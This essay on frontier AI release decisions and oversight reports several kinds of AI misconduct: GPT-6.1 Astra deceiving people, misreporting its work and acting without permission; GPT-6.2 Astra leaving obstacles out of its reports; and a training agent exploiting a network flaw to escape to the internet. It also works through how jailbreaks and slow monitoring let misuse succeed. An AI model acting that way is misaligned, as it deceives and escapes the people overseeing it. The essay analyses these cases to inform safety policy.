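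Irregular, an outside evaluator, was less impressed. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, meaning those with the strongest protections. Astra completed all of Irregular's network attack tasks, up from 94% for Sol, but was barely better at avoiding detection (52% against 51%). OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI could have used Irregular's finding to justify a lower rating, so the Critical rating counts in OpenAI's favour.

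The rating did not stop the release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and for a Critical model these must also be in place during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leaders who can reject the safety advice are also responsible for the company's sales. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes newer requirements, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the post, OpenAI writes that the advisory group "may" review these decisions, so some could go ahead without its review.

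### Why one Astra stayed inside and the next did not

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release in late September because the model had done badly on alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

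Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Part of the problem was that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A more persistent model may also push past a limit where it should stop.

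This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety. But Jain's published remarks include no scores, so outsiders can't tell what standard the model had to meet or how far it fell short. OpenAI also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, so it did not hold back the whole generation.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the news of the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of its tests, which says the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Jain had named communication about completed work as one reason for shelving GPT-6.1. Without scores for both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, it is hard to know whether the newer model had improved enough or OpenAI had become more willing to accept the fault.

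OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and changed what they refuse in response. Mowshowitz thinks this fixed only part of the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning its ability to help build better AI. Mowshowitz praises the company for admitting this, but doubts that the extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most. He adds that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, so an unchanged score means OpenAI is doing worse. That seems plausible, since the company also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing when it was being tested.

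The public version has additional filters for hacking requests, while security specialists verified by OpenAI can get tools with fewer restrictions (*OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026)). OpenAI's programme for these specialists, Daybreak, has a Blue tier with general models for defensive work and a Red tier with specialised models for finding and testing flaws.

### The training pauses

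A company can also delay a model at an earlier stage by pausing its training. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them for weaknesses. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer.

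The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to train offline found a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but it took about two and a half hours more to stop the training run, according to Mint. The response had also been much slower than the alarm in July. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models, along with any other use that involved tools. The agent ran on a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra.

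OpenAI had resumed by mid-November, after cutting its models off from the internet during training, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It now continually tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should not be able to. This is a sensible test, though a later, more capable model might find a way out that these teams missed.

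Neither pause kept new models from the public for long. When GPT-6 Astra launched, Engadget suggested it might be OpenAI's last major model for a while, but the next Astra arrived less than three months later. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says the ongoing safety work adds 20% to the computing needed during development.

### AISI's hardest hacking test

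In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step AISI cyber range that simulates a weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in three of ten.

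AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). The revision raised the implied annual growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold.

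AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. In early December, it announced that two models had beaten it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." At one new leader every seven weeks, about three models would have taken the lead while AISI was building the test.

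Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, management and research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI gave the agents only a goal, which was to obtain a scrambled copy of the research network's main administrator password.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
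| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is fairly strong evidence that it is reliable on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

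According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the models went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Infosecurity Magazine describes the two Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding ways in. That is probably right, but the comparison is indirect because AISI's result for Mythos Preview comes from an easier network.

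### How much the test resembles a real attack

AISI set up the network incorrectly, so the models started further inside it than intended. They still had no passwords, but they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur distinguishes breaking into a network from starting inside it. The headlines about Astra "breaking in" leave out this difference. AISI plans a new version with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

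The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff or AI system responding to attacks. Some of Windows' strongest password protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked security updates issued since September. All of this made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company. The missing security staff may matter most, since Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra avoided detection in only slightly more than half of its tests.

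AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed, and that a larger budget or a human guide might improve their results. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design of the test network, believes it may be better protected than many real networks. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks without human help.

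### What this means for a bypass

AISI tested the models with their hacking safeguards off, so the result does not show whether anyone can bypass the safeguards on the public version. OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter limits and that access to its security features requires separate verification, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

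It does change how much a bypass would be worth. The number of successful attacks depends on three things:

successful attacks = attempts × chance of bypassing the safeguards × chance that the unguarded model succeeds.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on networks like Zero Energy and get past the safeguards 1% of the time. Those ten bypasses would lead to almost no successful attacks with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run, but about ten with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI would have to make its safeguards ten times harder to bypass to reduce that to one.

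Monitoring is also less effective against a faster model, because a jailbreak has to keep working until the attack is over. Suppose monitoring has a 10% chance of stopping a misused agent in each hour. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would finish about 1% of the time (0.9^42.6 ≈ 0.01). At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, it would finish about 20% of the time, and at that model's fastest speed, about 57%. In practice, the chances in different hours aren't independent, because a disguise that gets past the monitor at the start may keep getting past it until the end.

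AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it. A skilled group can already break into networks, so its main gain may be the ability to make another attempt for $168. Someone without those skills would gain much more from a model that does the whole job by itself, but would first have to find a lasting jailbreak or get one from somebody else.

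OpenAI's safeguards may not delay misuse for long, because Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. They would arrive between January and March if the lag is counted from GPT-6 Astra's release, or between March and May if it is counted from GPT-6.2 Astra's.

### What governments can require

The five decisions in the table rested on company policy or on a request. The export order against Fable 5 showed that the US government can force a model offline, but the legal grounds were disputed. President Trump had issued an executive order on AI on 2 June, ten days before the export order, yet Gold wrote at the end of June that the United States still lacked a consistent framework for regulating AI. The White House accord that AI companies later signed is voluntary, as are the agreements under which CAISI and AISI test OpenAI's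 models. A company can decline to submit a model, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

The European Union has clearer powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so in a case like Fable 5's, Europeans might have used the model for days before officials could act.

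American states rely mostly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage the most severe risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, including reporting incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed its own law on advanced AI. The California and New York laws don't require companies to seek approval before a release, but they can penalize a company for ignoring its published policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for AI developers. OpenAI noted that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law currently requires. It could therefore drop those practices without breaking the law.

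The incident channel between the United States and China is for use after something has gone wrong. One government could use it to warn the other about a runaway agent or a stolen model, but it gives neither any say over when companies release new models.

### The case for delay

The best argument for delay is that people can use the time to fix flaws, which is the reasoning behind AISI's adaptation buffer. OpenAI recently gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated as highly severe. The model also helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.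 These are OpenAI's figures, but Mozilla has begun to release fixes.

People need time to check and apply software fixes. OpenAI has sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with suggested fixes. If, for illustration, the maintainers could handle 30 a week, they would need about ten weeks, which is longer than a leading model normally remains the most capable. Users would then have to install the updates. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, but many will need years to become that quick.

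Restricted release is better than delay alone for finding software flaws before attackers do. Giving a model first to people who maintain important software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives them a head start, whereas holding it back from everyone doesn't help anyone find the flaws sooner. The head start is worth less if the company leaves out maintainers of widely used software.

Delay also allows more testing, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the setback for the developer can be modest. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared about two and a half to seven weeks after the October date planned for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI lost ground to Google and Anthropic in that time, though it might have lost some of it anyway.

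### The case against delay

Defenders also lose access. In July, Hugging Face's staff turned to a Chinese open model because they could not use the leading closed ones. In ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio says that Daybreak Blue closes this gap. It should help organisations that have already signed up, but a small hospital that has never heard of Daybreak may discover that it needs access in the middle of an attack, and verification takes time.

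Rivals also keep releasing models when one company holds back. If one company withholds a dangerous ability and another releases it a month later, the public gains a month of protection and the cautious company loses customers. This argument against holding back is much weaker when the withheld model is well ahead of the others, as Mythos Preview was in April, because nobody else can release the same ability immediately. It is also weaker for faults in a model's behaviour. A rival's launch doesn't make an agent that misreports its own work safer to use, so OpenAI had good reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra whatever Google did.

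The objection to government control is that officials may decide without clear rules. A company that can't predict what will trigger a restriction can't prepare for it, and officials could favour one developer over another without having to explain why. OpenAI's complaint about the GPT-5.6 request was therefore reasonable. But OpenAI's own decisions have the same weakness, because nobody outside the company knows how much deception would have been too much for GPT-6.2 Astra.

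Published thresholds would answer much of this objection, whether a company or a government applied them. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" shows that someone can write a test before knowing the result. It is harder to specify which safeguards are sufficient once a model has passed the threshold, and whether the public got GPT-6 Astra in September depended more on that judgement than on the rating. A law could leave the judgement to the company but require it to give outside testers the final version for a fixed number of weeks and publish their findings. Each company would lose some of its lead time, but rivals selling in the same market would also have to wait.
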